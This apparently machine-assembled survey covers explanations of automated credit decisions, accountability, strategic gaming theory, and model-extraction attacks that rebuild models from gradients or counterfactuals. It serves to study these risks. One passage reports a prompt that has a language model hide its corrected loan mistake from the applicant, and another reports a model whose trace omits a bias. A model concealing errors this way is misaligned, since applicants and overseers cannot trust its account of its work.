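# Explaining automated decisions: what disclosure gives attackers and what it does to accountability

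## What explanations reveal and to whom

Banks, welfare offices and tax authorities use automated systems to help decide whom to lend to, whom to pay and whom to investigate for fraud. Many of these systems are scoring models, which take facts about a person and return a number, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will default. Researchers are now testing language models on the same work, giving them the application as text. For both kinds of model, the decision rule is the mapping from the facts of a case to an outcome, whether people wrote it or a model learned it from data.

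People who get an unfavourable decision usually want to know why, and the law often entitles them to some answer. An explanation here means any output, beyond the result itself, that gives the reason for a model's result. An explanation that the organisation stores with the decision is an explanation record. Every explanation discloses something about the model, its data or its rules. Does the disclosure help people copy the system, evade it or game it (that is, change their data to get a better decision without changing what the organisation wants to measure)? And when a decision goes wrong, does the record help anyone find out who was responsible?

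### One refused loan

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, worked through a refused credit-card application at the US bank Wells Fargo, using simulated data. They generated 50,000 customers from credit-bureau statistics and trained a neural network to estimate, from ten facts, the chance that an account would default within 18 months. The lender refuses anyone above 25%. One applicant came out at 29.4%, with no overdue accounts, a shorter credit history than average and three credit inquiries in the past year. (An inquiry occurs when a lender asks a credit bureau for someone's file.)

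Even without an explanation, a refusal reveals that a particular combination of facts led to it, but not which of those facts mattered.

The oldest kind of explanation is a list of main reasons, which US law has required of lenders since the 1970s. For this applicant it might read "length of credit history; number of recent inquiries". Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that lenders in practice name no more than four reasons and need not explain how a factor counted. They can write "length of residence", for example, without saying that it was too short. So the applicant learns that two inputs weighed heavily, but not how heavily or what else the model considered. The list also doesn't show what kind of system made the decision. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a test of language models as mortgage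 underwriters, the model picks its reasons from nine standard US codes, such as credit history and collateral, and the result looks like any other notice.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the result. Nair and colleagues began by choosing an approved reference profile, set at the 75th percentile of every input, with a default estimate of 1.6%. They measured the distance between the two cases in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. The applicant stood at −0.876 and the reference at −4.117, a gap of 3.241. Their method switches inputs from the reference's values to the applicant's, notes how far the score moves, and averages over every order in which the switches could happen. With only two inputs, the share of input 1 is

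E₁ = ½ { [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)] }

where f is the score in log-odds, D marks the declined applicant's values and A the approved reference's. For the refused applicant, credit history took 1.928 of the gap (59.5%), inquiries in the past year 1.010 (31.2%), card inquiries over two years 0.186 (5.7%) and average card balance 0.112 (3.5%).

Anyone holding these figures has the model's full list of inputs and the size and direction of each effect for this person. An input that scores zero here can still affect other decisions. Overdue accounts scored zero only because neither the applicant nor the reference had any. For a second refused applicant, who did have them, they accounted for about three quarters of the gap under the same model.

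A lender can turn an attribution into a list of main reasons by naming the factors with the largest shares, but this can omit useful information. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a case in which a short history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The attribution method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice that gives two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove the full 4, which would help the applicant more than correcting either factor in the notice.

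Lenders can also have a language model rewrite the attribution as a letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes one that gives a refused applicant's risk as 70% and compares the requested term of 48 months with an average of around 18 among approved applicants. The letter is easier to follow than a column of numbers, but it also discloses information about other people's successful applications that a bare attribution leaves out.

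A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have received the other outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The published figures allow a rough counterfactual for the card applicant. The 25% threshold is −1.099 in log-odds, and the application was 0.223 above it. The applicant's three inquiries added 1.010, or about 0.34 each, since the effect of inquiries in this model is close to linear. With two inquiries, the estimate would have been roughly 23% and the lender would have approved the application.

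That sentence shows, to within one inquiry, where denial becomes approval, which neither the list of reasons nor the attribution does by itself. It also leaves out credit history, by far the largest factor. Barocas and colleagues argue that a list of main reasons justifies a decision, while a counterfactual guides the person's next move and can hide that the outcome depended mostly on something the person cannot change. They treat gaming as one case of a wider mismatch between a model's inputs and what people do in the world. For instance, an inquiry drops out of a twelve-month count as it ages, and the applicant may then pass without being any better able to repay. They also warn that a lender which offers many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, may reveal enough for someone to rebuild the model, an attack known as model extraction.

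The newest kind of explanation is the reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before its answer. Suppose the lender gave a language model the same application and the lender's internal guide, as in the simplest design in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026). An invented trace might read: "Guide wants a manual check where history is under four years and inquiries are three or more. No arrears. Applicant mentions a new job. Exception for existing customers does not apply. Decline." An outsider who read this would learn of an internal threshold and an exception worth claiming, and would see that the model had considered a passing remark about a job. The ten-input scoring model could not have considered that remark.

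Real traces can be vaguer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model refusing a small loan wrote that the credit score was "simply too low to approve the loan". That application was full of grammatical errors. The model approved an application with the same finances written in flawless English. Neither published excerpt mentions the applicant's English. A lender can decide in advance what its lists or attributions will contain, but it has much less control over a trace.

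### Who receives an explanation, and who else gets it

An applicant wants an explanation to correct an error or do better next time. The caseworker must defend the decision or override it, an auditor looks for patterns across thousands of files, and a court wants the reason that applied when the decision was made. A competitor wants the decision rule without paying for the data behind it, and a fraudster wants to know which inputs to fake.

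A competitor or fraudster can apply for a loan and receive whatever explanation other applicants receive, though no lender intends to explain its decisions to them.

Organisations can write different texts for different readers. A prompt in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) has a language model reconsider a loan decision it got wrong. The model must write an analysis of the earlier failure and a separate, friendly message to the applicant that gives no sign of a correction. This keeps some details from outsiders, but it also means that the person with most reason to complain never learns of the mistake.

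Explanations written for one audience also reach others. Applicants forward letters to advisers or post them online, and litigants can put internal files before a court. A lender that uses an outside company's language model to write its letters has to send that company at least part of the applicant's profile. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency*, a work of political theory about algorithms in government, adds that lay people can seldom interpret technical explanations without help from experts, who often come from the companies that built the tools.

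In *SoK*, a survey of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) distinguish five such routes by how the attacker obtains the explanation.

The simplest way for an attacker to get an explanation is to apply for a credit card and read the reply. If the service stops giving explanations, an attacker may still be able to derive them. Someone who can submit many slightly different applications can use the approvals and refusals alone to work out which inputs matter, or to train a stand-in model and explain that instead.

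The attacker may also obtain a report the lender wrote for somebody else, by stealing or intercepting it or because the recipient shared it. Query limits do little to prevent this, and the report is sensitive because it may contain traces of the recipient's data. Privileged access covers material that normally only insiders see during training or debugging, such as a measure of how strongly each past customer's record influenced the model. Lastly, an organisation may publish a global artefact, such as a simplified copy of its model that shows the public how the model works in general. Controls on individual queries have no effect on the copy once it is published.

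The usual labels in computer security hide these differences. Researchers call a system a "black box" when outsiders cannot see its parameters, but a lender can keep every parameter secret and still give any applicant a precise attribution. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the service returns. They also distinguish the person who makes the query, the person whose data the explanation concerns, and the attacker, though one person may fill all three roles. For the same reason, they refuse to call any type of explanation safe or unsafe in itself. In their view, the right comparison is between an attacker who has the explanation and the same attacker with only the decisions and the same number of queries. Most of the studies they found concern tabular data or images. Attacks through language-model interfaces have received much less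 attention, so it is less certain how well this scheme fits reasoning traces.

### Responsibility, blame and accountability

Responsibility for a decision can mean several things. Suppose a credit bureau recorded one of the applicant's three inquiries by mistake. By the estimate above, the application would have been approved without that mistake, so the bureau is causally responsible for the refusal. So is whoever set the threshold at 25%, since the application would have passed at 30%, and so are the modellers who let inquiries count.

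The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for moral blame that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and consider the likely consequences, and the freedom to act otherwise. A caseworker who saw only the word "declined" and had no power to change it took part in the refusal, and so meets the first condition but not the other two.

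In the standard definition, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), accountability is a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. Bovens includes possible consequences because without them the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone is not enough either, because publishing something does not oblige any particular body to examine it. The lender may thus have to answer to a regulator for the refusal even if nobody on its staff deserves blame. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* similarly distinguishes everyday praise and blame from the organised, rule-governed practices of institutions, and argues that these practices bring moral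 benefits that ordinary blame cannot.

The refused applicant is a weak forum by Bovens's test, because they can read the notice but cannot question the modeller or impose a penalty. Pamuk argues that a counterfactual also shifts responsibility onto the applicant by presenting the refusal as a result of their own shortcomings. Pamuk lists five things an organisation could justify: the individual result, the rule, the goal the system pursues, the quality of its training, and its effects on society. Counterfactuals and disclosures about the model address only the result and the rule. Pamuk has governments in mind, but a bank's refusal letter also leaves out its choice of goal and threshold.

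A notice might still do good before anyone reads it. The US notice requirement rests partly on the theory that creditors who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, a theory Shanklin and colleagues trace in the legislative history. Bovens likewise expects actors to adjust their conduct because they anticipate a forum's judgement. Such an effect seems plausible to the extent that a regulator or court backs the applicant and the stated reasons are the real ones.

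Even a strong forum has trouble holding anyone accountable when many people each contributed a little. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes organisational conduct as the interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The Stanford Encyclopedia's classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

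Forums have ways round the problem, and these call for different evidence. A court that holds the organisation liable as a single body hardly needs to know who did what inside it. One that holds the top official answerable needs the chain of command. To judge individuals by their own contribution, which Bovens considers morally the most adequate approach, a forum needs a good deal more:

- who set the decision rule, including the threshold and any reference profile;
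- who supplied the model, and in which version, since the provider that built it and the deployer that uses it are often different organisations;
- who approved the decision, and whether that person could have decided otherwise;
- what information they had at the time, including the applicant's data as it then stood and any explanation on the screen.

None of the four explanations of the card refusal contains the first three items. The attribution assigns 59.5% of the gap to credit history but does not show who chose the 75th percentile as the reference or 25% as the limit. Nair and colleagues point out that in practice a person guided by the model may make the final decision, and the attribution would look the same whether or not a person did.

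The two kinds of content are also unequally useful to an attacker. A precise attribution or counterfactual helps someone forge an application, but it cannot identify the manager who approved a threshold. The manager's name, in turn, is little help to the forger. The fourth item is awkward because a forum can hardly judge a caseworker without seeing what the caseworker saw, which requires storing the applicant's data and the explanation together in one file that somebody could leak.

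## Theory: whether secrecy stops gaming

Organisations often keep decision rules secret because they fear gaming, especially in credit scoring. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this fear with school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with success at school, so a school could use it to select students. But books are cheap, and a family that learns of the rule can buy many without reading them.

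In theoretical models, hiding a decision rule can lead to more wrong decisions than publishing it. This result depends on a few assumptions about what people know and what the organisation expects of them.

### Gaming as a game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues have the decider move first and commit to a rule f, which gives each profile x either +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). Each person then looks at f and may change their profile from x to some other profile u, at a cost c(x, u). They choose

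Δ_f(x) = the u that maximises f(u) − c(x, u).

Going from refusal to acceptance is worth 2, so people move only if the rule would refuse them as they are and they can reach an acceptable profile for less than 2. They take the cheapest one. The decider wants its decisions to match h(x), the right answer for the person's original profile, and its error is

err(f) = the probability that h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f(x)).

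The decider can predict how people will respond to any rule and choose one that accounts for those responses. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to do this, with accuracy as close as desired to the best possible, when costs are "separable". Roughly, this means that each profile has its own cost and moving to a costlier one costs the difference, as with the books. For arbitrary costs, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a small amount of gaming.

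"Strategic Classification" (Hardt et al., 2016) calls secrecy "not a robust solution" to gaming, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. But its model assumes that everyone knows the decision rule exactly, so it can't show what effect secrecy would have.

### A hidden cut-off

Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 1, with the same number of people at every score. Those at 0.5 or above will repay and the rest won't. Anyone can raise their score by up to 0.2 without becoming more likely to repay.

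A bank that expects this sets its cut-off at 0.7 and publishes it. Everyone from 0.5 to 0.7 moves up to 0.7 and gets a loan. Nobody below 0.5 can reach 0.7, so the bank makes no errors, although 40% of the good payers have to put effort into looking better than they are.

Now the bank keeps the same cut-off but hides it, and people guess that it is 0.68. Those between 0.48 and 0.68 move up to 0.68, just short of the cut-off. Those between 0.68 and 0.7 believe they have already passed and do nothing. The bank refuses both groups, including every good payer from 0.5 to 0.7, who make up 20% of the population. If people guess 0.72 instead, they overshoot and pass, and the bank loses only the 2% of the population between 0.5 and 0.52, who think the cut-off is out of reach.

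A naive bank that ignores gaming and sets its cut-off at 0.5 gets very different results.

| Real cut-off | What people believe | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 (disclosed) | none |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 20%: refuses good payers from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 2%: refuses good payers from 0.5 to 0.52 |
| 0.7 | nothing, so nobody moves | 20%: refuses good payers from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (disclosed) | 20%: accepts bad payers from 0.3 to 0.5 |
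| 0.5 | 0.48 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 18%: accepts bad payers from 0.32 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | nothing, so nobody moves | none |

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, turned this comparison into a general measure. Write f̂ for the rule that people believe in, and err(f, f̂) for the decider's error when it uses f and people respond to f̂. Then

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

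A positive price means the decider would have done better to publish. With the cut-off at 0.7, the price is 20 percentage points when people guess 0.68 and 2 points when they guess 0.72.

It may seem odd that a guess only 0.02 too low does so much damage. The real and believed cut-offs disagree about just 2% of the population, those who score between 0.68 and 0.7. But people who game a rule do no more than they have to, so they gather right at the edge of what they think will pass, and any mistake about the edge affects all of them. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome depends on whether they respond to f or to f̂ the enlargement set, E:

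E = all x for which f(Δ_f(x)) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x)).

With the guess of 0.68, E runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and is ten times as large as the disagreement that caused it.

E contains people whom the decider judges correctly under disclosure and wrongly under secrecy (E⁺), and people for whom it is the other way round (E⁻). The price is therefore P(E⁺) − P(E⁻), which equals P(E) − 2P(E⁻). Everyone in E⁻ is already an error under disclosure, so P(E⁻) can't exceed err(f, f). It follows that the price must be positive whenever

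P(E) > 2 err(f, f).

Ghalme and colleagues split err(f, f) into the error of the best possible rule and the extra error from learning on limited data. Both are zero for the bank with the disclosed cut-off of 0.7, so secrecy adds error if there is any enlargement set. The naive bank has an error of 20% under disclosure, so it would need an enlargement set of more than 40% to meet the condition, and its set is never that large. The condition is sufficient but not necessary in general, so secrecy can add error even when the condition isn't met.

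The proof also shows that everyone in E is accepted under disclosure and refused under secrecy. In this model, secrecy therefore improves accuracy only if most people in E should have been refused.

### The price on real loan requests

To see how much secrecy might add to the decider's errors, Ghalme and colleagues took 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a platform on which individuals lend to one another. They used six facts that borrowers can change to some extent, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. They treated Prosper's risk grade as the correct answer, so the experiment measures agreement with the platform's grading, not repayment. The decider used the method of Hardt and colleagues. Each simulated borrower saw the facts and outcomes of m other requests, fitted a linear rule to them, and changed their own facts to satisfy it.

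A plain linear classifier was 84% accurate when nobody gamed it, and the gaming-resistant rule was nearly as accurate when borrowers knew it exactly. When they had to guess the rule from a few samples, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. It was still about 4 points lower when each borrower had 4,096 samples, far more than any real applicant would see. In the plots for 1,024 samples, most borrowers move in the right direction, but many stop short of the boundary, as the people who guessed 0.68 did.

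Secrecy added more error in a simulated population where each person had a single score drawn from a bell curve. The added error started at about 50 points and levelled off near 30 once people had around 100 samples, by which point their estimates of the rule were almost perfect.

Secrecy also hurt some borrowers much more than others. When borrowers had few samples to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy ones whom the disclosed rule would have approved were refused. To see who these people might be, Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's old social network and let each borrower learn only from friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have got a loan by doing nothing, but nearly all of their contacts had failed to get one. This gave the borrower a false picture of the rule, and the changes they then made led to a refusal. Another borrower had well-informed contacts, some approved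 and some refused, correctly concluded that no change was necessary, and got the loan.

All this assumes what the paper calls an optimistic firm, one that hides its rule but still designs it for people who know it. By hiding the rule, the firm also loses its knowledge of how people will respond. If the bank with the 0.7 cut-off found out that everyone was guessing 0.68, it could cut its errors from 20% to 2% by lowering the real cut-off to 0.68. Ghalme and colleagues prove more generally that a decider who knows how people's beliefs depend on its rule can learn a good rule again. They regard that much knowledge as unrealistic, and for most lenders it probably is.

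### When secrecy pays

The naive bank is a clear example of a negative price of opacity. It wrongly accepts 20% of the population when it publishes its cut-off of 0.5 and nobody when people know nothing, so the price is −20 points. The low guess that hurt the 0.7 bank is harmless here, because a bad payer who stops at 0.48 is correctly rejected. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price in a simulated population made of two overlapping bell curves, where it stayed negative however much people learned.

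They also point out that a decider that keeps a naive rule secret can in some cases do better than the best transparent one. So the theory supports transparency only for a decider that has already made its rule strict enough to withstand gaming. People then need to know how strict the rule is, or good applicants won't meet it.

### People who learn from past rules

Applicants often know the old rule but not the new one. Universities in some countries, for example, publish last year's cut-off scores, and students prepare to meet them. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) studied this as a repeated game in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* People arrive one at a time, the decider may change its rule after each person, and everyone responds to a weighted average of past rules. The latest rule has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so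 on, with γ between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, people respond almost entirely to the latest rule, and when it is near 1, they give nearly equal weight to all past rules.

The paper counts mistakes in the worst case. Let d measure how complicated the set of possible rules is, let k_out be the largest number of profiles that one person can switch to, and let k_in be the largest number of starting profiles from which people can arrive at the same one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case number of mistakes is

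- k_out · d when the decider reveals each rule, and
- at most (1/(1 − γ)) · k_in · k_out · d when it doesn't.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from people's memory. Even if a decider finds the right rule and switches to it, people keep responding to the old rules until their memory of them fades, and the decider meanwhile makes mistakes. With γ at 0.9, the factor is 10.

The k_in factor arises because the decider learns less from each mistake when the rule is hidden. Under a disclosed rule, someone who has no way of passing keeps their true profile, and the decider sees it when it wrongly refuses them. Under a hidden rule, they may change their profile anyway and still fail. People with many different original profiles could have ended up with the same new one, so the decider can't tell which of them it refused.

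Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some situations, but not that a decider must ever face both at once. The 1/(1 − γ) factor appears in a construction where k_in is only 2, and the k_in factor appears in one where people remember only the latest rule. A cautious method can keep total mistakes below a multiple of the number of possible rules, however long people's memories are. The bounds assume that the decider doesn't randomise, that the sequence of people is the worst possible for the decider, and that some rule would make no mistakes. They show how badly secrecy can go, and a real bank would presumably do better.

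Announcing a rule can also help a decider who does randomise. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) studies a decider who draws a rule at random each round. When people saw the drawn rule before responding, the decider's average number of mistakes per round, beyond those of the best fixed rule, shrank towards zero. When the rule was drawn only after people had responded, that average did not shrink towards zero for some sequences of people. Randomising protects the decider against an unlucky sequence of applicants, but hiding the drawn rule from them gains nothing in the worst case. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) keeps the same distinction and notes that much of the earlier work on this problem considered only deciders who don't randomise.

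### Revealing part of the rule

Most real explanations fall between publishing the rule and saying nothing. A list of main reasons, like the one in the card refusal, rules out some rules and leaves many others possible. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models a partial disclosure as a set of rules that must include the real one. People start with shared beliefs about which rule is in use, drop those the disclosure excludes, and weigh their chance of acceptance against the money or effort needed to change the details they are judged on.

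In one of their constructions, partial disclosure can work better than either full disclosure or secrecy. An unqualified applicant has a score of 0 and a qualified one has 0.4. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score reduces the applicant's payoff by the size of the increase. Both applicants believe there is a 20% chance that the cut-off is 0.1, a 10% chance that it is 0.5 and a 70% chance that it is 0.7. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.5.

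If the decider publishes the cut-off, both applicants move to 0.5 and both get in. If it says nothing, both move to 0.7 to be safe and both get in. If it truthfully announces that the cut-off is not 0.7, the applicants give 0.1 a probability of two thirds and 0.5 a probability of one third. For the unqualified applicant, moving to 0.1 is then worth 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57, while moving to 0.5 is worth only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so this applicant stops at 0.1 and fails. The qualified applicant gives up only 0.1 to guarantee acceptance and passes, so the decider makes no errors.

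In the paper's more natural-looking example, scores run evenly from 0 to 2, people at 1.9 or above are qualified, and the best cut-off to publish is 2. Everyone above 1 can reach it, so accuracy is only 55%. If people instead think that the cut-off is 1.8 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%, and the decider announces only that it is one of the two, accuracy rises to 100%. Unqualified people settle for 1.8, while qualified people are close enough to 2 that they make the extra effort to be certain of passing. However, the announcement tells people nothing they didn't already believe, so the example is really a case for silence. Silence works here because people happen to be wrong in a way that helps the decider.

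For one-dimensional scores like these, Cohen and colleagues also prove two results that hold whatever applicants believe about the rule, as long as the cut-off is at least as strict as the true standard. Full disclosure always gives the lowest possible rate of wrongly refused applicants, so an organisation that mainly wants to avoid turning away people who qualify has a reason to publish. Saying nothing never gives a higher rate of wrongly accepted applicants than full disclosure does, which gives an organisation some reason not to publish if it mainly fears accepting people who don't qualify. For anything in between, the organisation has to know what applicants believe. Even then, finding the best partial disclosure is NP-hard in general, though it becomes easy when applicants consider all the rules equally likely.

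*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes that people act cautiously rather than on these beliefs. The decider again publishes a set of possible rules and privately picks one, but people adapt only if they can satisfy every rule in the set. For example, an employer might announce that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates who are good at both have little to do, and the rest must prepare for both or give up.

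On an artificial data set that suited the idea, a rule that ignored gaming was right 62.9% of the time and the best fully disclosed rule 88.4%. Publishing a set of two rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and a set of three raised it to 99.2%. On US census data, with simulated behaviour and employment as the outcome to predict, accuracy also rose with vagueness but levelled off well before the maximum vagueness the experiment allowed. When Hikri and Rosenfeld instead took a rule designed for full disclosure and blurred it afterwards, accuracy soon fell to about 50%, no better than chance. This is a risk for any organisation that builds its model first and decides later how much to reveal.

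Hiding only the cut-off does less. If everyone knows how the score works and the bank gives a range for the cut-off, cautious people aim for the top of the range. In the earlier example, a bank that announced "somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7" would make the same decisions as one that announced 0.7. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that such a range has the same effect as a higher cost of moving. It can discourage gaming, but it can't raise accuracy above what the same kind of rule would achieve if nobody gamed it, whereas a set of quite different rules sometimes can.

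Vagueness also burdens qualified people, who must do more to be sure of passing. If the rule stays fixed, adding alternatives can only increase that burden. But in one simulation where the decider could also redesign the rule, the burden first fell as the number of alternatives grew and then rose slightly, which suggests that a regulator might aim for a moderate number. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) proposes a related approach for fairness requirements, in which people see which requirements the decider might be using but must work out from repeated dealings with it which one it has adopted.

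### Choosing which counterfactual to give

A counterfactual explanation also discloses part of the decision rule, but a different part to each person. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) examines which explanations a decision-maker should give if people will act on them. In the model, each refused person is told one profile that would be accepted, but doesn't know the rule or what others were told. They change to match that profile if the gain in their chance of acceptance is at least as large as the cost of changing. The decision-maker's gain from each acceptance is the probability that the person repays, minus a fixed break-even level.

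The decider may use at most k different counterfactuals across the whole population. The limit is meant to prevent model extraction, so k sets the balance between explaining decisions and protecting trade secrets. Finding the best set of k counterfactuals is NP-hard. But each new counterfactual adds less than it would have added to a shorter list, so repeatedly adding whichever one helps most is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. In experiments on lending and credit-card data, the paper's methods gave deciders a higher return than several alternatives.

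Under this scheme, the decider considers the profiles a person would be willing to move to and names the one with the highest chance of repayment, rather than the one that is easiest to reach. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez anticipate the complaint that this is selfish. They reply that the harder route leaves the customer in better financial shape and that the customer still finds it worthwhile. That seems reasonable if the customer's finances do improve. They assume this by treating someone who moves to a new profile as equally likely to repay as the people who already had it. They conclude that transparency raises the decider's return, but their assumption excludes gaming from the model.

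### Assumptions that decide the matter

Whether secrecy stops gaming depends largely on whether people can learn the rule anyway. Germans have donated their credit reports to OpenSCHUFA, a project that tried to reconstruct the country's main credit score, and attackers who use model extraction try to reconstruct a model by querying it. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, measured how fast an advantage from secrecy might disappear. Their decision-maker used a decision tree, a rule made of yes-or-no questions, and hid which of many candidate trees it was. People reported their outcomes to one another, with 5% of the reports wrong. On a card-fraud data set, hiding the tree worked well at first, but within 100 pooled reports accuracy had fallen to what it would have been if everyone had known the tree.

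They propose creating uncertainty differently, by having the decider publish two trees and pick one at random for each case. People can know exactly how this works and still not know which tree they will face. Compared with the best single disclosed tree, this raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on the fraud data, 8 on a set of consumer-credit records and 15 on housing data, and people couldn't reduce the advantage by pooling reports. It helped only when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. Two people with identical files can also get different answers, which a lender would find hard to defend to the applicant it refused. Outsiders would need some way to check that the choice was really random.

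These results seem to contradict those from the Prosper data, where secrecy did most harm when people knew least, but the deciders in the two cases expect different things. Geary and Gouk's decider picks its rule to suit the beliefs that people hold at the start, so it benefits from their ignorance until they learn. The optimistic firm picks a rule for well-informed people and then keeps them uninformed. A decider that anticipates gaming also needs to know what gaming costs, and most of these models take that cost as given. In practice it may change in response to the rule. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models future gaming costs as dependent on the decider's current decisions and uncertain to the decider. Nearly all the behaviour in this literature is simulated, so the field studies from Colombia and Kenya are a better guide to what people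 do when they learn a real rule.

The last assumption, whether changing the input also changes the outcome, can reverse the ranking of policies. If people in the bank example become as reliable as their raised score indicates, then publishing a cut-off of 0.5 leads everyone from 0.3 to 0.5 to move up and repay. The 20% error rate becomes a 20% gain in good customers. The cut-off of 0.7, which was perfect against gaming, now makes people from 0.5 to 0.7 do unnecessary work and gives those below 0.5 no reason to improve, since they can't reach it. Hiding a cut-off of 0.5 from people who know nothing about it still produces no errors, but nobody improves.

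A bank would therefore like to know which inputs people can game and which they can change only by becoming more creditworthy. It can't learn this from past data alone. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, citing Miller and colleagues, note that telling the two apart requires the full causal structure that links the inputs to the outcome. The same input can also allow both gaming and improvement. A customer can lower a card balance by paying it off, which reduces their debt, or by moving it to a card that the bank can't see, which leaves the debt unchanged.

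## Laboratory attacks that copy or evade a model

Security researchers have measured how quickly an outsider can discover a decision rule, whereas theories of gaming rest on assumptions about what people know of it. Most of the researchers' experiments concern model extraction, which means copying a model by using its responses to queries. Explanations usually reduce the number of queries needed, but the reduction ranged from about a thousandfold in one experiment to none in a few others.

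### What one explanation is worth

Suppose a lender has a linear model with two inputs, a and b, and approves anyone for whom 2a − b is at least 3. An outsider who knows neither the weights nor the cut-off submits the point (1, 2), which scores 0, and is refused. That rules out some possible models but leaves infinitely many. To find the boundary from approvals and refusals alone, the outsider can take one point that passes and one that fails, test the point halfway between them, keep the half in which the answer changes, and repeat. Ten rounds narrow the gap about a thousandfold and give one point practically on the boundary. Two such points are enough to determine the line, while a model with ten inputs requires ten points, or about 100 answers.

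A gradient explanation reports how fast the score changes as each input changes. In a linear model, those rates are the same everywhere and equal the weights, here (2, −1). *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that one gradient therefore reveals all the weights, however many inputs there are. The attacker then needs only one search, using ten of the model's answers, to find the cut-off.

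If the model is linear, an attribution like the one Nair and colleagues computed for the refused card applicant is nearly as revealing. Each input's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference profile's value, so anyone who knows the reference can divide the share by that difference to recover the weight.

A single counterfactual can reveal the whole rule. The nearest point to (1, 2) on the lender's boundary is (2.2, 1.4). The step between them is (1.2, −0.6), which is 0.6 times the weights (2, −1). The step points along the weights because the shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, and the weight vector is also perpendicular to the boundary. The new point lies on the boundary, so putting it into 2a − b gives the cut-off of 3.

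How much an attacker learns from the nearest counterfactual depends on how the lender measures distance. A lender that prefers to suggest few changes might add up the changes to each input instead of using the straight-line distance. The nearest counterfactual would then be (2.5, 2), which raises a by 1.5 and leaves b unchanged. An attacker would learn one point on the boundary and that a weighs more than b, but not how much more. In the card example, the advice to have one fewer inquiry also changed only one input.

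*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) extends the analysis to robust counterfactuals, which stay valid if the person's data change slightly. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attacker can still recover a linear model exactly from a few well-chosen queries, as long as the service computes its counterfactuals exactly.

### Gradients from neural networks

One gradient isn't enough for a neural network, because its weights on the inputs change from place to place. Milli and colleagues studied small networks of the form

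f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0), summed over h hidden units.

Each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. The surfaces where units switch divide the possible inputs into cells, and the network is linear within each cell. An attacker who sees gradients can move along a random line to find where the gradient changes. Each change equals one unit's weights, except possibly for the sign, which the attacker finds by solving a further set of equations. The attack takes on the order of h log h queries, where h is the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of input features, d. An attacker who sees only the network's output needs at least on the order of d·h queries. The proof for the gradient attack requires the units' weights to be linearly independent, so it doesn't cover networks with more hidden units than input features.

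For larger networks they used a cruder method, training one copy to match the original's outputs and another to match both its outputs and its gradients. The targets were networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) or small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Network copied | Queries with outputs only | Queries with gradients |
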